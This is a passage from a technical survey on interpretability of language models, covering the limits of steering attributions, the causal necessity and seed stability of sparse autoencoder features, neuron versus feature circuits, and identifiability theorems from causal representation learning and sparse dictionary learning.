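Their general result is that no score computed only from activations and outputs on observed prompts can determine the effect of pushing the activation in a direction in which it never varied on those prompts. To prove this, they add to the network a function that is zero on every observed activation and has an arbitrary slope in the new direction. All the scores stay the same, but the effect of the intervention can take any value.

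The result matters because researchers steer along directions in which the prompts don't vary. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven in a group, so the activations in each group varied along at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, but parts of a prompt that never change would still add none.

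With access to the network, a researcher can compute the missing slope. For an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activation $H$ and an output $F$, Guo and colleagues define the attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

the first-order effect of the edit averaged over prompts. They compared it with the change that a linear regression on the feature's activity would predict, using four language models, one SAE for each, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers.

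For features chosen by FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between features, the median attribution was 2.8–4.6% of the regression coefficient. Small steering experiments matched the attribution almost exactly. When the researchers ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the regression.

Those last figures make the regression look worse than guessing because it used only the last position of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted each of those predictions as wrong. Averaging over positions removes most of this problem, but the regression and the attribution still had opposite signs for between 16% and 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average.

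A feature's rank can be a misleading guide to its effect on the model's output. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd changed the activation a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish".

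Guo and colleagues call the example post hoc because they wrote the selection rule after seeing the overall results. The rule admitted only cases where features chosen by attribution had the larger effect. On the matching prompts for Lebanon and Italy, ablating the same 23rd feature raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.015.

A comparison over 28 combinations of model and task gives a better idea of how often the rankings fail. Each candidate feature was steered by an amount equal to its highest observed activation, to check which method had ranked the most influential feature first. FDFI ranked it first in 3 combinations, the regression coefficient in 1 and the attribution in 16. Random choice would have done so in about 3. The attribution had an advantage because it used the same prompts as the steering test. On fresh prompts, sets of features chosen by attribution had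 larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, but their lead over the sets chosen by FDFI was within the margin of uncertainty.

Intervention-based weights also have a limit, because effects measured one at a time may not add up. On the Italy prompt, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features. The summed gradients predicted that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely.

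In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found what may be the same problem with edges. They measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one in a network trained to contain a known circuit. The best gradient method scored 0.81, while exact patching of each edge separately scored 0.28, below the random baseline of 0.44. They suggest that effects measured separately may predict joint effects poorly, though the exact method also used fewer examples.

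### Are the features necessary?

Features that respond to a single word offer an unusually clear test because the researcher knows which output to measure. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such features by comparing decoder directions with the vectors a model uses to represent input words. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they ablated random features of similar strength from the same SAE.

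Ablating the single-word features lowered their word's logit more than ablating the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The table's last column gives the share of features whose word stayed near its old rank after the ablation, based on decoding the same layer directly. "Near" means no worse than twice the old rank, with some allowance for top-ranked words.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Word kept its rank |
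|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, ablating features lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. If the other logits stay the same, this cuts the word's odds by about 2% and 23%. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as ablations in late layers, which acted on the output more directly.

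Cho and colleagues describe the LlamaScope features as locally redundant, meaning that when one is removed, others make up for it. But a word would also keep its rank if the removed feature had contributed little, so the last column doesn't show which explanation is right. The table also doesn't show that LlamaScope is responsible, since the SAEs come from different networks.

The two Gemma models allow a cleaner comparison because each has SAEs from two families. On Gemma-3-1B, changing the family doubled the number of significant layers. Cho and colleagues also matched 627 features from the two families by word, and the BatchTopK features had larger effects. They suspect that the difference comes from the training data, the dictionary size or some other part of the training recipe, rather than the activation function. BatchTopK makes features compete for a limited number of places and GemmaScope's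 JumpReLU does not, but when they compared SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B that differed only in the activation function, JumpReLU had larger effects than TopK. A researcher who shows that a feature for some word matters in one SAE can't assume that its counterpart in another SAE matters too.

### Neurons, features or trained directions?

If the dictionary affects the graph this much, one option is to build the graph from neurons instead. Neurons don't change with an SAE's seed, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the large size of neuron circuits, the usual objection to them, to two choices made in earlier comparisons.

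Part of the difference in circuit size came from the choice of unit. Circuits shrank by a factor of about 100 when they were built from the units inside an MLP block, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, instead of from the coordinates of the block's output. The remaining difference came from the attribution method. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing gradients. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for subject-verb agreement, which is close to the number of SAE features needed.

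The evidence is mixed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about a tenth the size of equally important neuron circuits. Those circuits came from a form of integrated gradients, which may account for part of the difference. A circuit's size depends on the attribution method as well as the network, so a small circuit is weak evidence that its units are the right ones.

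A graph with few nodes can still have many edges. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

The researchers also traced how Llama answers questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study that used learned features had found similar groups in another model. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction, and weakening the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states. The agreement between the two studies suggests that a change of basis can preserve the main steps of a computation better than it preserves the individual units. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose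 the 23 neurons by hand and knew the earlier groups.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares the bases directly by measuring how well each can locate a variable specified in advance. For multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question lists its answers as A to D with the right one last, and another question has its right answer in second place, labelled Q. Moving only the position variable from that question to the original should produce "B", while moving the letter variable should produce "Q".

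The benchmark uses publicly available SAEs. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, it learns which units to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions for each variable. These are the interchange intervention accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Basis | Gemma-2-2B, letter | Gemma-2-2B, position | Llama-3.1-8B, letter | Llama-3.1-8B, position |
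|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) |
| Neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) |
| SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) |

SAE features did worst in every column. (On a task about carrying the one in addition, they roughly matched principal components.) They did worse even than neurons, which here are coordinates of the residual stream that nobody expects to be natural units. This counts against using SAE features to locate a variable the researcher already has in mind, but it is weaker evidence against using them to discover unexpected ones. DAS has the best averages, as expected, because it builds its directions to fit the hypothesis, but at the best layer neurons located the letter better than DAS did.

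The variable is a hypothesis about the network, so a low score may mean the basis is poor or the algorithm is wrong. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, entries that used nonlinear maps or training improved the scores substantially. These gains are harder to interpret because a more flexible search can also fit a false algorithm.

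### What could survive a new dictionary?

No published study appears to have rebuilt one circuit from SAEs trained with different seeds and compared the graphs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes closest, rebuilding circuits for three tasks with about 65,000 features per SAE instead of 16,000. Within each task, the circuits reused the same features about as consistently as with the smaller SAEs, with a slight drop for addition. The paper did not match individual nodes across the two SAE sizes.

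Some of the answer follows from the arithmetic. Whatever the dictionary, the features and the error add up to the activation. If $\Delta$ marks the change between two inputs, then at any one layer and position

$$\nabla m \cdot \Delta\mathbf{x} = \sum_i (\nabla m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)\,\Delta f_i + \nabla m \cdot \Delta\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the SAE. The right side is the sum of the simple gradient estimates of all the nodes' effects. The network therefore determines the total, and the dictionary affects only how it is divided among the nodes. If the total is 1, one SAE might assign 0.7 to a single feature, 0.2 to a second and 0.1 to the error, while another assigns 0.3 to each of three features and 0.1 to the error. The exact effect of replacing the whole activation also doesn't depend on the dictionary.

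The effect of replacing a subspace also stays the same if both dictionaries lead the researcher to the same subspace. The intervention changes $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + P(\mathbf{x}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{x})$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace, so it doesn't depend on the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such agreement, although the shared region they found was very large. Setting a group of features to zero, by contrast, removes $\sum f_i\mathbf{v}_i$, which depends on the encoder, so two groups that span the same subspace can still have different effects.

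Node identity isn't protected in this way, since many features have no counterpart under another seed. The number of edges can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't, just as one arrow from $A$ became two from $U$ and $V$. Thresholds make this worse. Suppose a feature has an average effect of 0.12, and a larger dictionary splits it into two features that are each active on half of the prompts, so that each has an average effect of 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, the graph includes the original feature but neither of the two new ones, although their combined effect is the same.

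Graphs also vary when the dictionary stays fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different prompt templates for the same task produce systematically different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines an extreme case, in which two circuits that share few edges both preserve the model's performance on the same task. A comparison across seeds would therefore need a baseline that measures how much circuits built from one SAE differ when only the prompts change.

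## When can hidden variables be recovered from data at all?

Features and circuits change with the random seed, the dictionary and the prompts. Better training might remove some of that variation, but no training method can recover variables that the data don't determine. Causal representation learning, a field that tries to infer hidden factors and their causal relations from raw data such as images, has produced theorems about when the data determine them.

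### Three grades of recovery

Suppose hidden factors $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ generate the data through an unknown function, $\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{z})$, and a learner computes estimates $\hat{\mathbf{z}} = f(\mathbf{x})$. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) compares the two through the combined function $h = f \circ g$, which maps the true factors to the estimated ones. The factors are identifiable up to a class of functions if $h$ belongs to that class for every $f$ that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The estimates that fit form an equivalence class, and the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

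In the best case, $h$ can only reorder and rescale the factors:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = PD\,\mathbf{z},$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix and $D$ a diagonal one. If the factors are rainfall in millimetres and wind speed in kilometres per hour, the learner might return wind speed in miles per hour first and rainfall in inches second, which is harmless. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, use a slightly looser version, in which each estimate is an invertible function of exactly one factor. The learner could then also return the logarithm of the rainfall.

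A weaker grade is recovery up to blocks. The factors fall into groups $B_1, \dots, B_K$, and the learner recovers each group without separating its members:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{B_k} = \Psi_k\big(\mathbf{z}_{B_{\pi(k)}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ reorders the groups and each $\Psi_k$ is invertible. For example, a learner might separate an object's position from its colour but describe the position along tilted axes. It could then support the claim that position affects some output, but not that horizontal position does.

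In the worst case, $h$ may mix all the factors together, so the estimates don't isolate any factor or group. A causal claim can still be safe if it has the same truth value for every member of the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues define an identifiable quantity as one that is the same for every member of a class and differs between classes.

### Why independence is not enough

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1), and rotate them by 45°:

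$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. Since $u^2 + v^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2$, the pair $(u, v)$ has exactly the same density, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A learner who assumes only that the factors are independent and Gaussian can't find out which pair generated the data, however much data there is. The same goes for every other angle.

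If the mixing is linear, this problem arises only with Gaussian variables. Suppose instead that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are coin flips with values $+1$ or $-1$. Then $u$ is zero exactly when $v$ isn't, so the rotated pair is dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence by searching for the coordinates in which linearly mixed, non-Gaussian data become independent.

When the mixing can be nonlinear, we can't recover hidden factors from unlabelled data without additional structure, even if the factors are independent. For any two independent continuous factors, we can stretch each one until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45°, and then undo the stretching. The two results are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors, but each depends on both originals. Joshi and colleagues credit the general conclusion to *Nonlinear Independent Component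 Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019).

Causal relations among the factors are no easier to recover. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) points out that, in a linear model, observational data can always be explained by independent factors. Each original factor is a weighted sum of independent outside influences, so we can treat those influences as the factors and absorb the causal arrows into the mixing. The resulting model has no causal arrows between its factors and fits the data equally well.

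### What restores recovery

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues list several kinds of extra structure that do allow recovery, and the rotated Gaussians show how two of them work.

Auxiliary information, such as a label for the source of each observation, can make hidden variables recoverable. Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ both have variance 1 in news articles, but $s_1$ has variance 4 in novels. Then $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated in the articles, as before, but have a correlation of 0.6 in the novels. Only the original pair, $s_1$ and $s_2$, is uncorrelated in both sources, so we can use the labels to recover them, up to order and scale.

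Correlations across time can also make hidden variables recoverable. Suppose $s_1$ changes slowly, with successive values correlated at 0.9, and $s_2$ is drawn independently at every step. The current value of $u$ then correlates at 0.45 with the next value of $v$, while $s_1$ and $s_2$ are uncorrelated with each other across time.

Researchers can also assume that the factors have few causal arrows among them, or that the mixing function has a restricted form. These assumptions can rule out mixtures, but researchers can't check them without access to the factors. In experiments on CausalVerse, a benchmark with known factors, Li, Sun and colleagues found that how much a causal constraint helped depended strongly on the training task used with it.

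### How many interventions does recovery take?

A theorem in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) suits neural networks unusually well because it allows more hidden factors than observed coordinates, as superposition does. It assumes that $q$ hidden factors affect one another linearly and without cycles, that each has its own independent, non-Gaussian disturbance, and that the data are a fixed linear mixture of the factors. A perfect intervention on a factor removes every arrow into it in the causal graph. Except in degenerate cases, data collected without interventions, together with data from one perfect intervention on each factor, determine the graph, the strengths of its arrows and the mixing, up to the order and scale of the factors, and in the worst case all $q$ interventions are necessary.

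We can check this with two factors, where $Z_2$ affects $Z_1$:

$$Z_2 = \varepsilon_2, \qquad Z_1 = 2Z_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \mathbf{x} = Z_1\binom{1}{0} + Z_2\binom{1}{1}.$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

$$\mathbf{x} = \varepsilon_1\binom{1}{0} + \varepsilon_2\binom{3}{1}.$$

ICA can find these two directions because the disturbances aren't Gaussian. Intervening on $Z_1$ cuts its arrow from $Z_2$, which changes the second direction from $(3,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The difference is twice the first direction, which shows that the arrow existed and had strength 2. If the researcher had intervened only on $Z_2$, neither direction would have changed, and a model with no arrow, in which the factors mix along $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, would have fitted all the data. Since nobody knows beforehand which factor is the cause, guaranteeing recovery requires interventions on both.

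When there are more factors than coordinates, covariances alone aren't enough to recover the factors, even with an intervention on every factor. Recovery requires finer statistics, which Gaussian data don't provide.

Other theorems relax the linear assumptions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) keeps the causal relations linear but lets the mixing be nonlinear. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* requires neither to be linear.

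| Causal relations | Mixing | Interventions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | one perfect intervention per factor |
| linear | nonlinear | one perfect intervention per factor |
| any, two factors | nonlinear | one perfect intervention per factor, plus undisturbed data and a condition that excludes special cases |
| any, any number of factors | nonlinear | two different perfect interventions per factor |

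If a researcher can observe the $d$ factors directly, $d-1$ interventions are enough to find the causal graph in the linear case. Inferring the factors as well requires only one more, for a total of $d$. These interventions are hard to carry out because each must change a single factor that the researcher hasn't found yet.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

An SAE instead relies on the assumption that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ equals $D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and the code $\mathbf{z}$ is sparse, with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Even if we know the dictionary, more than one such code might produce the same activation.

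The spark of a matrix $D$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Three directions in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent but all three together are dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the standard result that a code with fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for its activation. If two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries each produced the same activation, $D$ would send their difference to zero. That difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so this is impossible if the spark exceeds $2k$.

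In the plane, codes are therefore unique when limited to one active feature but not when two are allowed, since the unit vector at 60° is also the sum of the unit vectors at 0° and 120°. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, so codes with up to 384 active features can be unique.

Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so directions that are nearly dependent cause trouble too. Two unit vectors one degree apart are independent, but swapping one for the other moves the activation by less than 0.02. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such cases by requiring

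$$\left|\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2} - 1\right| \le \delta$$

for every sufficiently sparse $\mathbf{z}$ other than zero. When $\delta$ is small, clearly different codes produce clearly different activations.

If the dictionary is unknown as well, the data must also contain enough different supports, where a code's support is the set of features active in it. If "blue" and "square" only ever occurred together and in fixed proportion, no amount of data could separate them. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that $k+1$ examples of every possible support of size $k$ are enough for recovery. With 4,096 features and $k = 40$ active at a time, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports.

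*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) guarantees uniqueness with far fewer supports. Roughly, each feature must be the only one shared by all the supports that contain it, as when three features occur in the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Twelve well-chosen examples are enough for those three features, but for 4,096 features with 40 active, the same formula gives about $10^{98}$ examples of each support. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary may well be unique with much less data. However, they can't justify a claim of uniqueness for any SAE that researchers train in practice.

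### Do sparse autoencoders meet the conditions?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace RIP with a weaker condition that researchers can estimate. It applies only to combinations of features from pairs of supports that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation well, and if the supports and activation values vary enough. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

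They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, two encoders that share the three directions in the plane could still represent the vector at 60° with different features. This matters for causal work because setting a feature to zero removes its direction multiplied by its activation value.

The experiments used several dictionary designs, trained from different seeds on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. AbsTopK allows negative activation values. The third design adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the new condition, and the fourth adds an encoder that works in several steps.

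| Design | Reconstruction error | Departure from the condition | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

After features are matched across runs, the overlap is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.40 corresponds to about 23 shared features out of the 40 active in each run, so nearly half of the active features differed between two TopK runs even though the runs' feature directions looked fairly similar.

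Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello conclude that the learned dictionaries approximately satisfy the condition and that the codes are therefore nearly identifiable. The table only weakly supports this, because their measure averages the departures from the condition, while the theorem depends on the worst one. The penalty also improved the measure but reduced the overlap, and the design with the best reconstruction had the least stable codes.

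Tests on synthetic data show that training can fail even when there is a right answer to find. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the matched directions of two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.61, while the fourth design reached 0.999. Part of the gap arises because the synthetic codes included negative values, which TopK can't represent. The simple encoder was also a problem. AbsTopK runs agreed on the directions (0.94) but not on which features were active (0.49). When a standard sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, agreement on the active features rose to 0.91.

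Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use a definition of recovery that allows feature splitting, where another dictionary divides a feature into several pieces that add up to the original direction. Their theorem requires few active features per activation and directions that are nearly at right angles. It also requires that, for any two of the $n$ features, the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also present be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$.

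Language is far from meeting that condition. With 16,384 features, the limit is about 0.8%, but "starts with E" is present in 100% of occurrences of "elephant". The uniqueness theorem for atomic features also requires combinations that don't occur in language.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic result for a simplified SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, which they prove generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two coordinates, and the second and third point in opposite directions:

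$$\mathbf{x} = 0.5\binom{1}{0} + 1.0\binom{0}{1} + 0.8\binom{0}{-1} = \binom{0.5}{0.2}.$$

The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first. No other method could have done better from this activation alone, because most of the second feature has cancelled against the third. Extreme sparsity makes recovery possible again because only one feature is active at a time, so nothing cancels.

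### Learning from pairs of texts

A researcher can also look at what changes between two texts. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced in 2025, take the difference between the representations of paired texts and rebuild it from a few learned directions. Subtracting removes what the texts share, and the researcher doesn't need to know how many concepts changed.

According to Joshi and colleagues, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to order and scale, if the changes are diverse enough. Suppose some pairs of reviews differ only in sentiment, some only in topic and some in both. If $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the directions for the two concepts, the differences are multiples of $\mathbf{s}$, multiples of $\mathbf{t}$ and sums of such multiples. The directions $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ account for all of these differences,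 and no other two directions do so with as few active features.

Now suppose that every positive review is about films and every negative one is about restaurants. Each difference is then a multiple of $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$, and a single feature explains all of them. Steering along it would change both the topic and the sentiment. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The researcher would have to find or write a positive review of a restaurant.

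### The same answer or the true one?

Two kinds of success are easy to confuse here. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate them. Write $f$ and $f'$ for the representations that two optimal training runs produce, and $\mathbf{u}$ for the true hidden factors. A method is statistically identifiable if every such pair satisfies

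$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \epsilon$$

for some harmless change $h$, such as a reordering. It is structurally identifiable if every run satisfies

$$\|h \circ f - \mathbf{u}\| \le \epsilon.$$

If all runs are close to the truth, they are also close to each other, so the second property implies the first. The converse is false, because runs can all agree on the wrong factors. Suppose the true factors are $U$ and $V$ from the earlier example, with variance 2.5 each and a correlation of 0.6. Every run of principal component analysis will return $A$ and $B$ instead, because the variance is greatest along $A$.

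Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that a network's internal representations agree across runs, up to rotation and a small error, if its outputs are identifiable and the later layers don't distort distances much. ICA can then resolve the rotation. They tested this on pairs of separately trained networks. For two copies of Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 with the best reordering of coordinates and 0.150 with the best rotation. ICA, which finds its coordinates without using the second network, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, closing about a quarter of the gap between those two figures. For one pair of image models trained to fill in masked patches, it closed nearly 60% of the gap.

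Further assumptions are needed to show that the features models agree on are the true factors. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must also roughly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. Simple synthetic images can come close to meeting these assumptions. On such images, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for keeping factors separate from 0.39 to 0.65, although the researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings.

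The seed comparisons in earlier sections are evidence only about statistical identifiability. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello treat statistical identifiability as a bare minimum, arguing that two SAEs with different candidate mechanisms can't both be right. That holds if each SAE is supposed to have found the network's one true set of variables. But both can be correct as descriptions, just as the models over $A$ and $B$ and over $U$ and $V$ were.

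### Can researchers measure recovery?

Researchers can score how well a method recovered the hidden factors in synthetic data because they already know what those factors are. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested the usual scores on representations they constructed themselves, so any wrong result came from the score rather than from failed training.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one estimate and averages the correlations. In Spirtes's two-particle example, the mixtures $C = 2P_1 + P_2$ and $D = P_1 + 2P_2$ can serve as estimates of the positions $P_1$ and $P_2$. If the positions are independent and have equal variance, each mixture has a correlation of 0.89 with its paired position, so the MCC is 0.89. If the positions instead correlate at 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99. This would look like almost perfect recovery, even though the mixtures have not changed.

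MCC also doesn't penalize omissions, and a representation that kept only one factor out of ten got a perfect score. With too few samples, even noise can score high. Random numbers unrelated to the factors scored 0.83 when there were half as many estimates as samples. A study of a language model with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred prompts has many more estimates than samples, so it is well within the range where noise can score high.

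Another score, DCI-D, measures whether each estimate helps to predict only one factor. For a representation that mixed all the factors, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of estimates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. SAEs with large dictionaries also have many more estimates than factors. The $R^2$ score, which measures how well a trained predictor can reconstruct the factors, avoided most of these errors. However, it doesn't distinguish separate factors from linear mixtures of them, so $C$ and $D$ would both get perfect scores. These tests don't show that any published result is wrong, but a high score on a synthetic benchmark is weaker support for an SAE design than it appears.

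### From the world's factors to the network's variables

Theorems about hidden factors concern whatever generated the data. An interpretability researcher wants the variables that a network uses, which may be different. Suppose a method perfectly recovers $A$ and $B$ from a network whose output is $Y = A$. Recovering $B$ is a success by the theory's standards, but $B$ has no effect on the output. Identifiability can settle which candidate to test, but the researcher then has to intervene on it to find out whether the network uses it.

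Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, connect the two kinds of variable in a special case. They consider a classifier trained to the best possible loss, where the log-odds of the labels depend linearly on the hidden factors. If the layer before the final readout has enough coordinates, its activation must have the form

$$\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{z}) = A\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{z}),$$

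where $A$ is a matrix and the readout ignores $\boldsymbol{\nu}$. If the factors are also sparse and a spark condition holds, sparse dictionary learning can recover them individually from the first term. With too few coordinates, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

This gives some reason to expect that a well-trained network represents the factors that matter for its task. But it applies only to the last layer and does not constrain $\boldsymbol{\nu}$. An SAE trained on the whole activation must also reconstruct $\boldsymbol{\nu}$, so some of its features may describe quantities that the readout never uses.

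There may be no single correct list of factors either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe a circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A learner may be right to return two of them or all four, depending on the task.

The results on sparse dictionaries carry over more directly, because they concern sums of directions and don't require the directions to stand for anything in the world. If an SAE met their conditions, its features would be a unique sparse description of the activations. The impossibility results also carry over, because they don't depend on whether the data come from a camera or from a model's activations.

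The intervention theorems transfer less well, because setting an inferred candidate such as $U$ can change several true factors at once. The nonparametric theorems require each intervention to change only one factor, though the researcher doesn't need to know which one. To check that only one changed, the researcher would already need the factors that the theorem is meant to recover. The common practice of setting a feature to zero is also a problem, because *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* has to exclude interventions that fix a factor at a constant value.

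Editing prompts is a partial way around this. A researcher who changes "The teacher" to "The teachers" has intervened on the subject's grammatical number without finding it in the activations first. Such edits can stand in for the interventions in the theorems when a writer can change the concepts separately. They are rarely perfect. This one, for example, also adds a letter and may change how the model divides the word into tokens. Edits also can't reach a variable that corresponds to nothing in the text.

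Interpretability researchers also have an advantage that the theory doesn't assume, which is that they know the function from the activation to the output. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are independent standard Gaussians, so the activations can't distinguish them from their rotated versions $u$ and $v$. If the output is

$$Y = |A| + |B| = \sqrt2\,\max(|u|, |v|),$$

then $A$ and $B$ contribute separately, whereas the effect of changing $u$ depends on $v$. That is a reason to prefer $A$ and $B$, and it comes from the network instead of the data.

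But if the output is $Y = A^2 + B^2 = u^2 + v^2$, it is the same function of the coordinates however the axes are rotated. Observing this output, with or without interventions, therefore can't single out one pair of axes. The causal variable is then the distance from the plane's origin, and a researcher who reports two separate features has added a distinction that isn't in the network.

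## Can causal abstraction tell a right choice of variables from a wrong one?

Activations alone often can't settle the choice of variables, but the network's behaviour might. Causal abstraction tests a set of variables by checking whether interventions on them change the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any algorithm passes this test on almost any network if the alignment map, which relates the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, can be any invertible function. The test can therefore reject a wrong choice of variables only if researchers restrict the map.

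### What counts as an abstraction?

The formal definition treats the algorithm as a graph with no loops or randomness, made up of input nodes, inner nodes for intermediate results, and an output node. An abstraction map $\tau$ translates each state of the network into values for the algorithm's nodes, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the basic requirement as

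$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is any permitted intervention. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the answer must be the same.

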